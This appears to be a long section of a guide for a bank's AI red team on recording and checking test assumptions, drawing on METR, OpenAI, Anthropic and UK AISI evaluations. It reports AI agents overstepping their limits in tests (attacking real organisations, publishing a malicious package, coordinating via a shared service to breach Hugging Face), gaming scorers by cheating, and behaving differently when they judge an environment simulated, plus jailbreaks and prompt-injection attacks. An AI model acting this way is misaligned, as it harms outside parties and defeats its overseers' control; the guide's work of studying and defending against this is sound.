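The closest published equivalent to a register for AI comes from METR, a research organisation that tests whether advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. Its tests measure capabilities and are not red-team attacks, but like a red team, METR has to rely on things only the developer knows.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a new "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered before the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. But readers of the GPT-5 report could not see exactly what OpenAI had confirmed. Sato said on the forum LessWrong that METR had redacted the checklist's specific language, and that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

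The next report was more open. In November 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, and published a table pairing its own key assumptions with summaries of what OpenAI had asserted. The last column below adds what depends on each assumption.

| METR's assumption | OpenAI's assertion | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage the model to hide information or mislead the evaluation | Relevant capabilities were not artificially suppressed, and there was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning | METR's use of the model's written reasoning, in which it found no evidence of deliberate underperformance |
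| The model is not suddenly much better at underperforming or tampering | Its capabilities match the trend expected from the growth in computing power used for training | The judgement that it could not mislead METR significantly without leaving traces |
| METR's results agree with OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knows of nothing that contradicts them, and has shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | The judgement that the measured score is not far too low |
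| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security | OpenAI does not rely on it for critical safety work, and some human oversight covers security-critical tasks | The judgement that the model has not tampered with the evidence |
| METR's forecast for the next six months uses reasonable assumptions | OpenAI shared confidential information about them | The conclusion that further development would pose low risk |

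METR states that it assumed these assertions were true and did not independently verify them. In the register, all five would have "developer's statement" as their ground, and their result would still be open.

METR's interpretation of its results depended more on these assumptions than its main measurement did. METR estimated that the model could complete half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 42 minutes. It then tested how some possible errors affected this figure itself. The figure rose to 3 hours 28 minutes when METR left out seven faulty tasks, and to 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted cheating attempts as successes. Neither adjustment changed the conclusion. But METR had no comparable way to find out whether OpenAI knew of a technique that would have doubled the score.

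Asking can also improve the developer's knowledge. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR requested similar assurances and followed them up in writing and in interviews with employees. One set of follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about whether its training methods might make the models' reasoning harder to monitor. Ticking a box on a checklist would probably not have revealed this. For the later review of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and METR (2026) listed the non-public evidence separately from the public evidence so that readers can see which claims outsiders cannot check.

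The developer's information mattered more in the June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR's main measurement no longer produced a usable result. METR (2026) found that the model cheated often, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR trusted neither figure and relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

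For the same evaluation, OpenAI updated its answers to key claims in a questionnaire from earlier in the year, part of a pilot project covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Answers about a previous model would not have been enough. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the companies could withdraw from the pilot without public notice, and that METR's need for good relationships with them influenced how hard it pushed back on redactions. A red team that hopes the bank will hire it again has a similar reason not to press for proof.

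Some assumptions have no available test. METR wanted to know whether future models that misbehave less will really be safer or will only have learned to avoid detection. It considers this impossible to validate in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators should still run their tests in such cases, but that nobody should draw conclusions about a model beyond those tests. They want regulators to require developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and to halt development if the justifications are inadequate. If nobody can show that the test copy matches the live service, the bank's red team can follow the milder part of this advice by reporting what happened on the test copy and leaving A7 open.

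## Assumptions about guardrails

Three of the eight assumptions on the bank team's list are about guardrails: no separate filter removes account data from answers (A3), refusals come from the model (A4), and the guardrails work equally well in every supported language (A8). A fourth, that the test copy matches the live service (A7), determines whether the team's results apply to real customers. All four are easy to get wrong because a current system may have several layers of guardrails, and a tester typing prompts sees only their combined effect.

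### The layers of a current system

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company prepared its GPT-6 Astra model for release in September 2026. It lists three layers of protection against cyber abuse: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around the model, and "offline detection and threat disruption", which roughly means finding abuse afterwards and acting against those responsible. A classifier is software that sorts material into categories such as harmful and harmless. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can add its own layers, such as a system prompt and a limit on how many messages each customer can send.

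A red team may assume that a model trained to refuse certain requests refuses the same things for everyone, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that can refuse more when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk. The model also applies stricter limits to users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18. Red-teamers send many suspicious messages, so OpenAI might flag their accounts. They would then test a stricter model than ordinary customers get, and would report that the guardrail is stronger than it is for those customers.

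The system prompt can forbid things that the training allows. For example, the bank might tell its assistant to discuss only the logged-in customer's accounts. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.99 per cent on tests of whether users could override instructions of this kind. A team that relies on this score to conclude that the bank's rule will hold is also assuming that the bank's prompt still contains the rule. If someone has deleted it, the team could spend a day attacking a missing rule and then wrongly blame the model for ignoring it.

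An AI system may have several kinds of guardrail, but teams often picture a single filter on the model's inputs or outputs that catches everything. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists several kinds, including blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Both catch only what somebody has already listed, whereas a classifier may recognise something new. A team that sees a blocklist stop one phrase and assumes a classifier did it will greatly overestimate the protection against other phrases. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added "activation classifiers", which check the model's internal activity, rather than the text, for signs of cyber abuse. A team that asks only whether a filter is on the input or the output would miss them.

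Monitoring can connect messages that look harmless on their own. Astra can run with what OpenAI calls "safety context", which combines warning signs from several conversations, so a new chat may not be the fresh start that testers tend to assume. Suppose a tester makes the same request in ten separate chats from one account and gets ten refusals. If warning signs from the first chat carried over to the other nine, the results are not independent, and the team has much less evidence than it thinks.

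Account-level enforcement, such as a ban, may come hours or days after the message that caused it. A tester who gets a forbidden answer may therefore believe that nobody noticed, and the report will overstate what a real attacker could do before losing the account. The team could also lose its accounts during the test if nobody has told the model's supplier about it.

Rate limits cap how many messages an account can send in a given time, and they affect what test results mean even if they never slow down someone testing by hand. Suppose a model resists 99.99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 1 per cent for 100 attempts, 10 per cent for 1,000 and 63 per cent for 10,000. An attacker limited to 100 messages a day would need more than three months to send 10,000. Real attempts are not independent,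 because attackers learn from the replies, but a team testing without the limit could still find in an afternoon a failure that would take a customer months to find.

Experience with other chatbots is a poor guide to any of these layers. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported finding vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Protection varied by company, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025).

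### What a refusal shows

Suppose a tester asks a bank's assistant for another customer's balance, the assistant replies that it can't help with that, and the tester writes "The model refuses" in the register. A separate filter could have produced a similar reply, so the tester can conclude only that something in the system stopped the request.

Even when a customer's balance stays private, it matters whether the model refused the request or a filter blocked it. If a filter blocked it, the model may never have seen it, in which case a tester who spends the next day trying different wordings will learn nothing about the model. If the tester then reports that the model refuses such requests, the bank might later decide that it no longer needs the filter and remove the only guardrail that was working.

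The bank can settle the question more reliably than the red team because its engineers can look up which component stopped the request. Developers also test layers separately. OpenAI tested jailbreaks (inputs designed to bypass a model's refusals) on Astra without its production safeguards, and it warns that the results measure only one layer. The red team could ask the bank for a similar arrangement. If the bank declines and won't share its logs either, A4 should stay open, and the report should say only that the system refused.

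### Protection in different languages

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can degrade outside English, particularly in languages with little training text and in messages that mix languages. Two joint tests by government institutes show how large the differences between languages can be.

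*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes a test of two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Singapore's institute led the work, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The teams translated 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking into nine other languages, although some languages received only part of the set. Another AI model, then people who knew the language, judged whether each answer was acceptable. The human verdict counted when it differed from the model's.

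On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Most other languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. The gaps were larger for jailbreaking, where at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Japanese is widely used, so a team that checks only languages with little training text could miss a serious weakness.

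On privacy, which the bank cares about most, English trailed the best other language by about 8 per cent for one model and 14 per cent for the other. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the best of several languages is often ahead partly by luck, and there were only 148 privacy prompts. They are still a good reason not to assume that English is always the safest language.

A model can also fail equally often in two languages but on different requests. The Canadian team found that the models were about as likely to give an unacceptable answer only in English as only in Cantonese. Most of these differences came from the answers themselves, not from inconsistent marking. The bank team could therefore count as many refusals in Spanish as in English and still miss a request that gets past the guardrails only in Spanish.

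Refusals are hard to count. In several languages, the models began with a warning and then gave some of the harmful information anyway, and the AI judge often rated these answers acceptable because of the warning. It disagreed with the human markers on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. Refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi also tended to avoid a direct "no", which would seem impolite. A tester who searches for the local equivalent of "I can't help with that" would miss some indirect refusals and count some harmful answers as refusals.

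The next joint test is more relevant to the bank, whose assistant can look up accounts, because it used agents, which are models that can take actions with software tools. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks openly asked for help with fraud or with obtaining private information. Others were innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained hidden malicious instructions. In a third group, the agent could go wrong through carelessness, for instance because two people in the address book had the same name.

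| | Vij and colleagues | Seah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the models did | Answered prompts | Carried out tasks with simulated tools |
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Full set per language | 699 prompts | 156 tasks |
| Average score of each model | 85.1% and 73.7% acceptable | About 46% and 23% passed |
| English against the rest | Slightly ahead overall, behind on privacy | Ahead for one model but not the other |
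| Disagreement between AI and human judges | Up to 18.9%, depending on language | 15–36% for one judge, 23–41% for the other |

Weak guardrails don't fully explain the agents' lower scores. An agent could fail some of the innocent tasks by refusing them or by being unable to use the tools, and about 30 per cent of innocent tasks in English ended in such execution failures. Translation also caused problems when it changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern between languages and noted that a difference of two per cent is only about three tasks.

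Both exercises based their results on a single run. The earlier one also used models that are now old, since the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) described the work in February of that year. The results are therefore weak evidence about a model that a bank would use in October 2026, but they are a reason not to take A8 for granted. Neither exercise included Spanish, so the bank team will have to run its own comparison. With 50 requests in each language, one different answer changes the result by two percentage points.

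### The guardrails that users meet

A red team can describe the guardrails in its test accurately and still mislead the system's owner, because customers may use the system with different guardrails, sometimes more than the test had. OpenAI runs most of Astra's safety tests without system-level safeguards to check that the model behaves well on its own, but it tested answers to users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place. The scores in the system card therefore don't all describe the same product.

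Guardrails sometimes change before anyone can retest them. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different forbidden requests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying the final version. The Decoder reports that the problem was in the deployed version, while Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* does not specify the version.

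After this test, there was not enough evidence to assume either that the GPT-5.5 jailbreak still worked or that the updates had fixed it. UK AISI had found the jailbreak before the updates and could not confirm that they fixed it.

Developers also misconfigure their own tests. Nineteen days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI corrected its results on HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions, because it had set up the earlier evaluation wrongly. HealthBench doesn't test guardrails, but a bank could easily make the same kind of mistake when preparing a test copy.

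A7 is too broad to catch such problems. The team could replace it with one line for each layer, such as "On 5 October 2026, the output filter in the test copy has the same version and settings as the one in the live service." A bank engineer can check this by comparing two configuration files. If the settings differ, the team can ask the bank to change them or state the difference next to every result it affects. This comparison doesn't check whether the test copy is properly isolated from the live service, which is a separate assumption.

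### What deeper access changed

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the best accounts of how information changes testers' beliefs about guardrails. On 12 September 2025, both companies described their work with UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

CAISI initially overestimated the guardrails on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), early access to the product helped CAISI understand its architecture, and CAISI later red-teamed the released version. It found two security flaws but at first thought that other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. After further analysis, it found that it could get past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself. The combined attack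 worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems that the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

CAISI's testers were right that the product had other protections but wrong to think they would hold against a combined attack. A register with one line per guardrail could miss this kind of error too, since each line might be true while the team's conclusion about the whole system was false. The bank team could add an entry about how two layers work together, such as "If the output filter fails, the account tool still refuses to look up a second customer."

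UK AISI had much deeper access. From May 2025, it tested OpenAI's guardrails against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, its internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitored conversations. It also switched off selected protections so that testers could examine one part at a time. The two organisations met about once a week, and OpenAI made new configurations to test based on UK AISI's findings.

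UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain classifiers, and others led it to change the product or how it enforced its policies. Testing the whole product was especially useful because it revealed configuration faults that let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation. A team that tested only the classifier might have found that it worked well without noticing that some material never reached it.

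OpenAI had also switched off account bans for UK AISI, so the testers could continue long after a real attacker might have lost access. Near the end of the work, finding a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. UK AISI concluded that monitoring would probably catch someone developing such an attack and that a ban would eventually follow. The ban was a prediction, because nobody had tested it with enforcement switched on.

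Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access to its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. Both institutes received versions of the system ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so that they could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then see how each added protection affected it. They could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked, which showed them something ordinary users can't tell: whether an answer that got through had nearly been blocked or had not looked suspicious at all.

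Anthropic also shared details of the architecture, known vulnerabilities and its rules on specific kinds of content, which it says helped testers "target high-value testing areas rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". The testers changed Anthropic's beliefs in turn. One universal jailbreak revealed a class of weakness that patching the single attack would have left in place, so the company restructured its safeguards. Anthropic credits the institutes with "pressure-testing our assumptions" and showing where its threat models needed more evidence.

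These are the companies' own accounts of work that reflects well on them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that non-public tools and details of the safeguards helped its evaluations. But nobody compared these teams with similar teams that had less access, and neither company published a list of what the testers believed beforehand. Deeper access very likely helped, but the accounts can't show how many mistaken assumptions it corrected or whether a written list would have corrected them sooner.

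Giving a red team extra access also makes its results harder to apply to ordinary attackers. OpenAI says some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for malicious users to find without the same access and expertise. If the bank gives its red team the filter's settings, the team should record which findings depended on them. The bank can then judge who outside the company, if anyone, could reproduce those findings, such as a customer or a former employee.

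### What UK AISI asks developers to state

A red team would need to make fewer assumptions if developers wrote down what their guardrails are supposed to do. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out how developers of advanced models should do this for guardrails against misuse. It has five steps, which the bank could adapt for its assistant.

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. The bank's policy might be that customers may see only their own records. The matching requirement is that the safeguards must prevent a logged-in customer from obtaining anyone else's. UK AISI considers it valuable to add which attackers the developer has in mind and what it is assuming, for example that the attacker has one ordinary account and no help from staff.
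2. List the safeguards. System safeguards, such as refusals and filters, stop someone who is using the system from getting harmful results. Access safeguards, such as bans, keep attackers out altogether. Maintenance safeguards keep the others working over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This can include red-teaming the whole set or individual parts, and outsiders should either produce the evidence or assess it.
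4. Plan regular reassessments, because people may discover new jailbreaks after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also provides a template with questions for developers to answer. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* contains an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

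The first two steps would help the bank team most. A list of safeguards would show whether the bank believes it has an output filter, which is the subject of A3. The team would learn from the list of named attackers whose behaviour to imitate. If the bank has considered only ordinary customers, the team could ask whether a call-centre employee with access to the assistant's settings should count as an attacker too.

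The team would still record the answers in the register as "developer's statement" until someone checked them. Some lines might stay blank, because UK AISI accepts that developers can withhold commercially sensitive details from some of the people involved. For example, the bank might confirm that an output filter exists but refuse to say what it looks for. The team could then mark A3 as false and add a new assumption about what the filter catches, with "guess" as its ground.

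## Assumptions about capabilities, deployment context and the test environment

The other four assumptions on the bank team's list concern what the assistant can do (A2 and A5), what it can read (A6) and where the team tests it (A1). Mistakes about the test environment had the worst consequences in 2026, when models being tested at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

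### Why "the model cannot do this" is a weak assumption

One success proves that a model can do something, but a failure proves much less, because the cause may be the prompt, the tools, the time allowed or the task. Suppose a tester asks the bank's assistant to compare two accounts and it looks up only one. The tester might write "The assistant can make only one lookup", even though a clearer request would have produced two. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show its full ability.

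In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a new test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. This tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal system prompt and harness, the software that connects a model to its tools.

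Suppose a model breaks into a server in 10 per cent of runs with a bare set-up and 0.1 per cent of runs with the normal one. The model presumably has the same skills in both, but a tester sees only what it does. A tester who does 100 runs with the normal set-up has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no break-in, and could easily conclude that the model doesn't know how to break in.

Short tests of a single agent can also miss abilities. OpenAI found that agents using extremely large amounts of reasoning drove most of the July incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that agents working together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others.

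Some failures are not evidence about a model's ability. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. METR explains that some tasks were impossible because the flaw the model was supposed to use could not be exploited.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In an analysis of its own incidents, Anthropic simulated one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of the simulated runs. The figure was roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, but they acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. The 30 per cent may therefore not apply to environments they believe are real, and Anthropic is cautious about the result for this reason.

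Asking the model doesn't settle the question. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from several points in the original incident after editing the evidence about whether the environment was real. When that evidence pointed more strongly to a real environment, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

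The bank team could add the entry "The assistant treats made-up customers as it would treat real ones." The team can't use real customers to check this, but it can make the same requests about obviously fake records and about realistic ones. A clear difference would count against the entry. Matching results would give it only weak support, because the assistant might have recognised both sets as fake.

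Capability scores also go out of date within months. METR's estimates of how long a task OpenAI's models could complete rose from under three hours in November 2025 to about 11 hours in June 2026. METR did not trust the later figure, but a team still relying on the 2025 score in summer 2026 would probably have planned for a model that was much too weak.

General judgements become outdated in the same way. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) wrote that misaligned systems, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, "currently appear to pose very little risk" or misbehave only in artificial scenarios. They added that this might change as agents became more capable, and it did within about a year.

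A "cannot" entry should therefore include the set-up and the number of attempts as well as the version and date. For A5, the team could write "On 5 October 2026, version 4.2 made no second lookup in 20 attempts with five different wordings." Better still, it could ask the bank's engineers whether the software limits the number of lookups. A software limit will remain when the supplier releases a more capable model, which may be able to do things the current model lacks the skill to do.

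### Questions about the deployment context

Assumption A6 is that the assistant reads only documents written by bank staff. The team could discover that this is false by asking who can add documents. The table lists the main questions for the bank, each with an assumption that the answer could disprove.

| Subject | Questions for the bank | Assumption at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What can the assistant read, and who can add to it or change it? | Only bank staff write the documents it reads |
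| Tools | Which tools can it use, and can it pass the output of one to another? | It can look up accounts but can't change them |
| Permissions | Does each tool act with the customer's authority or the bank's? | The account tool can reach only the logged-in customer's records |
| Users | Who uses the assistant, including staff and other software? | Every user is a customer who has logged in |
| Logging | What does the bank record, and how soon does somebody read it? | Someone would quickly notice one customer making hundreds of lookups |
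| Updates | Who can change the model, prompt, tools or documents, and will they tell the team? | Version 4.2 will stay in place throughout the engagement |

The bank's main worry is that one customer could see another's balance, and that risk depends most on whose permissions the account tool uses. If the tool uses the bank's permissions, the model's good behaviour may be the only safeguard. If it uses the customer's, the database should reject a request for another customer's balance even if the model sends one.

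The first lesson in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, January 2025), from Microsoft's AI red team, is to understand what the system can do and where people will apply it. In one case, the team tested an AI video-processing service and found an outdated video component. An attacker could have used it to reach internal systems by uploading a specially made file. A red team that assumed the danger lay in the model would have spent its time writing prompts and missed the outdated component. In another case, the team connected a language model to speech software to show how someone could automate phone scams.

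Parts that look safe separately can be vulnerable together, as CAISI's combined attack on ChatGPT Agent showed. Sinha and colleagues add that proper controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends that red teams ask, while a system is still being designed, how its components might interact in unexpected ways and whether the planned oversight is practical. The bank's team arrived after the design stage, but it can still ask the engineers the same questions.

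Published work suggests that many AI red teams skip the pre-engagement stage, when teams would normally settle such questions. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on red-teaming ordinary computer systems. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage. The papers on ordinary systems covered the stages of red-teaming better, but none described an attack on an AI component. Some of the AI teams may have prepared carefully without reporting it, so the review is better evidence of what teams publish than of what they do.

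A case from OpenAI shows how a tool can make a seemingly harmless model risky. On 8 May 2026, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so the task was effectively impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent did have access to Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages so that agents wouldn't need the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent tried and failed to reach the files through Artifactory, but incidentally left a file there.

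Four days later, an agent with a similar problem deliberately left a note asking others for a missing file. From 13 May, more agents found such notes and began writing their own. OpenAI had given them a shared login to the service, so they didn't need a security flaw to do this. Together, a model that fills in spreadsheets and a store of software packages let agents that were supposed to work separately exchange information, though each looks harmless on its own.

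The bank's assistant could have a similar weakness if it can save notes and read them later. The team should ask whether a note from one customer's conversation can appear in another's.

Tools also determine how much harm a bad output can do. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them and no email went out. A team assessing a similar agent would want to know whether it could run such scripts and whether anyone would notice.

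### Test environments that were open to the internet

Anthropic measures its models' hacking skills with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve hidden information from another machine. An outside firm, Irregular, built some of the environments. Anthropic assumed these had no internet access and told the models so in its prompts, but they were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

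Three models then attacked real organisations:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs, it attacked the real company, and it reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
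- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real, but usually carried on when Anthropic later reran parts of the incident.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the three cases at the time. Anthropic began a review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and found them the next day. The review eventually covered 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything either. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that the earliest case had gone undetected for about three months.

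Anthropic's review had assumed that its search would find every run with internet access, but the search missed some. The company found the missed runs in August while preparing records for METR. They included a fourth, even earlier incident, from January 2026, which had gone undetected for longer. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

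In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

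Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own, while it added more layers. A new classifier blocks a model's attempts to escape or use unexpected internet access, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution, and monitor runs as they happen.

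Testers should also now write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access." The old wording presents an assumption as a fact, and Anthropic thinks it may have led Claude to question whether the systems it found were real. The new wording still applies if the network is misconfigured. Prompts must also now state which targets and actions are allowed, which the originals did not.

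Monitoring also needs checking. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the past incidents, those that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviews the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

In August, Meta confirmed a press report that one of its models had breached another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. A spokesperson said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. The model exploited a vulnerability in an outside service and made changes to the company's internal systems. Meta said the model had not escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software. Google also traced an incident to a misconfigured test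 environment connected to the internet.

These cases show that a team that hires a specialist still needs to check the specialist's work. If a contractor builds the bank's test copy, the team should record "The test copy is isolated" as an assumption based on the contractor's statement until someone has tested the connection. Anthropic and Meta both used Irregular, but the cases do not show that they were victims of the same mistake.

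### Agents that defeated the isolation

OpenAI's mistake was harder to find. The company had tested its sandbox and believed it isolated agents from the internet and, in most cases, from each other. But the agents could all reach Artifactory, which connected to the internet to download packages and had security flaws that nobody knew about. During ExploitGym evaluations in July, agents used Artifactory to communicate with each other and reach the internet.

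METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on a message board that the agents had created, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

The two investigations explain the attack a little differently. OpenAI emphasises agents' attempts to cheat by finding solutions online. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly assumed the scorer would also check how they got them. METR's account is independent, but its three investigators had only six days at OpenAI and around 1,300 records of agents' actions, and they had to leave much of the analysis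 to AI tools that were often unreliable.

OpenAI had several warnings that the isolation was failing:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory |
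| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed after repairs |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the attack |

People at OpenAI had evidence against the isolation assumption about six weeks before the July evaluations, but the evaluations went ahead. The leaders handling the July outage did not realize the message board was important. An assumption can remain in a plan after someone has disproved it if that person doesn't know who is relying on it.

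OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, removed Artifactory from that research environment and, on 25 July, shut down all use of the model mainly responsible. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models in all training and evaluations that involve tools. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, although it made the improvements already knowing what had happened.

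It also changed what happens when nobody is sure whether an alert is serious. In June, the run continued because staff did not think they had to stop it. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

A simple connection test would probably have exposed the open environments at Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI's sandbox might well have passed the same test, because direct connections could fail there while an indirect route stayed open. The bank team's planned check for A1, that a connection to the live database is blocked, could also miss an indirect route, so it should cover every service that the test copy can use.

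### Tests with deliberate internet access

UK AISI reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the internet during a cybersecurity test. Isolation had not failed, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, reports that an agent faked identities to plant malware. OpenAI disclosed two more cases of its own the same day. A test with internet access depends on the model staying within its limits or on someone stopping it in time. When an evaluation of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic now works with the outside testers to check whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its scope.

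An October case shows that providing a safe copy of a website may not be enough. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language account of a BleepingComputer report from 16 November, describes an experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs. The company asked agents to obtain the official answers to non-existent problems from a mathematics test owned by the research organisation Epoch AI. The task was deliberately impossible, and the company repeatedly told the agents never to give up.

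On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website, and Epoch noticed the activity. After the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents recognised the substitution and returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. The account is second-hand, so the details are uncertain. If they are right, the move relied on the agents accepting the copy as the real site.

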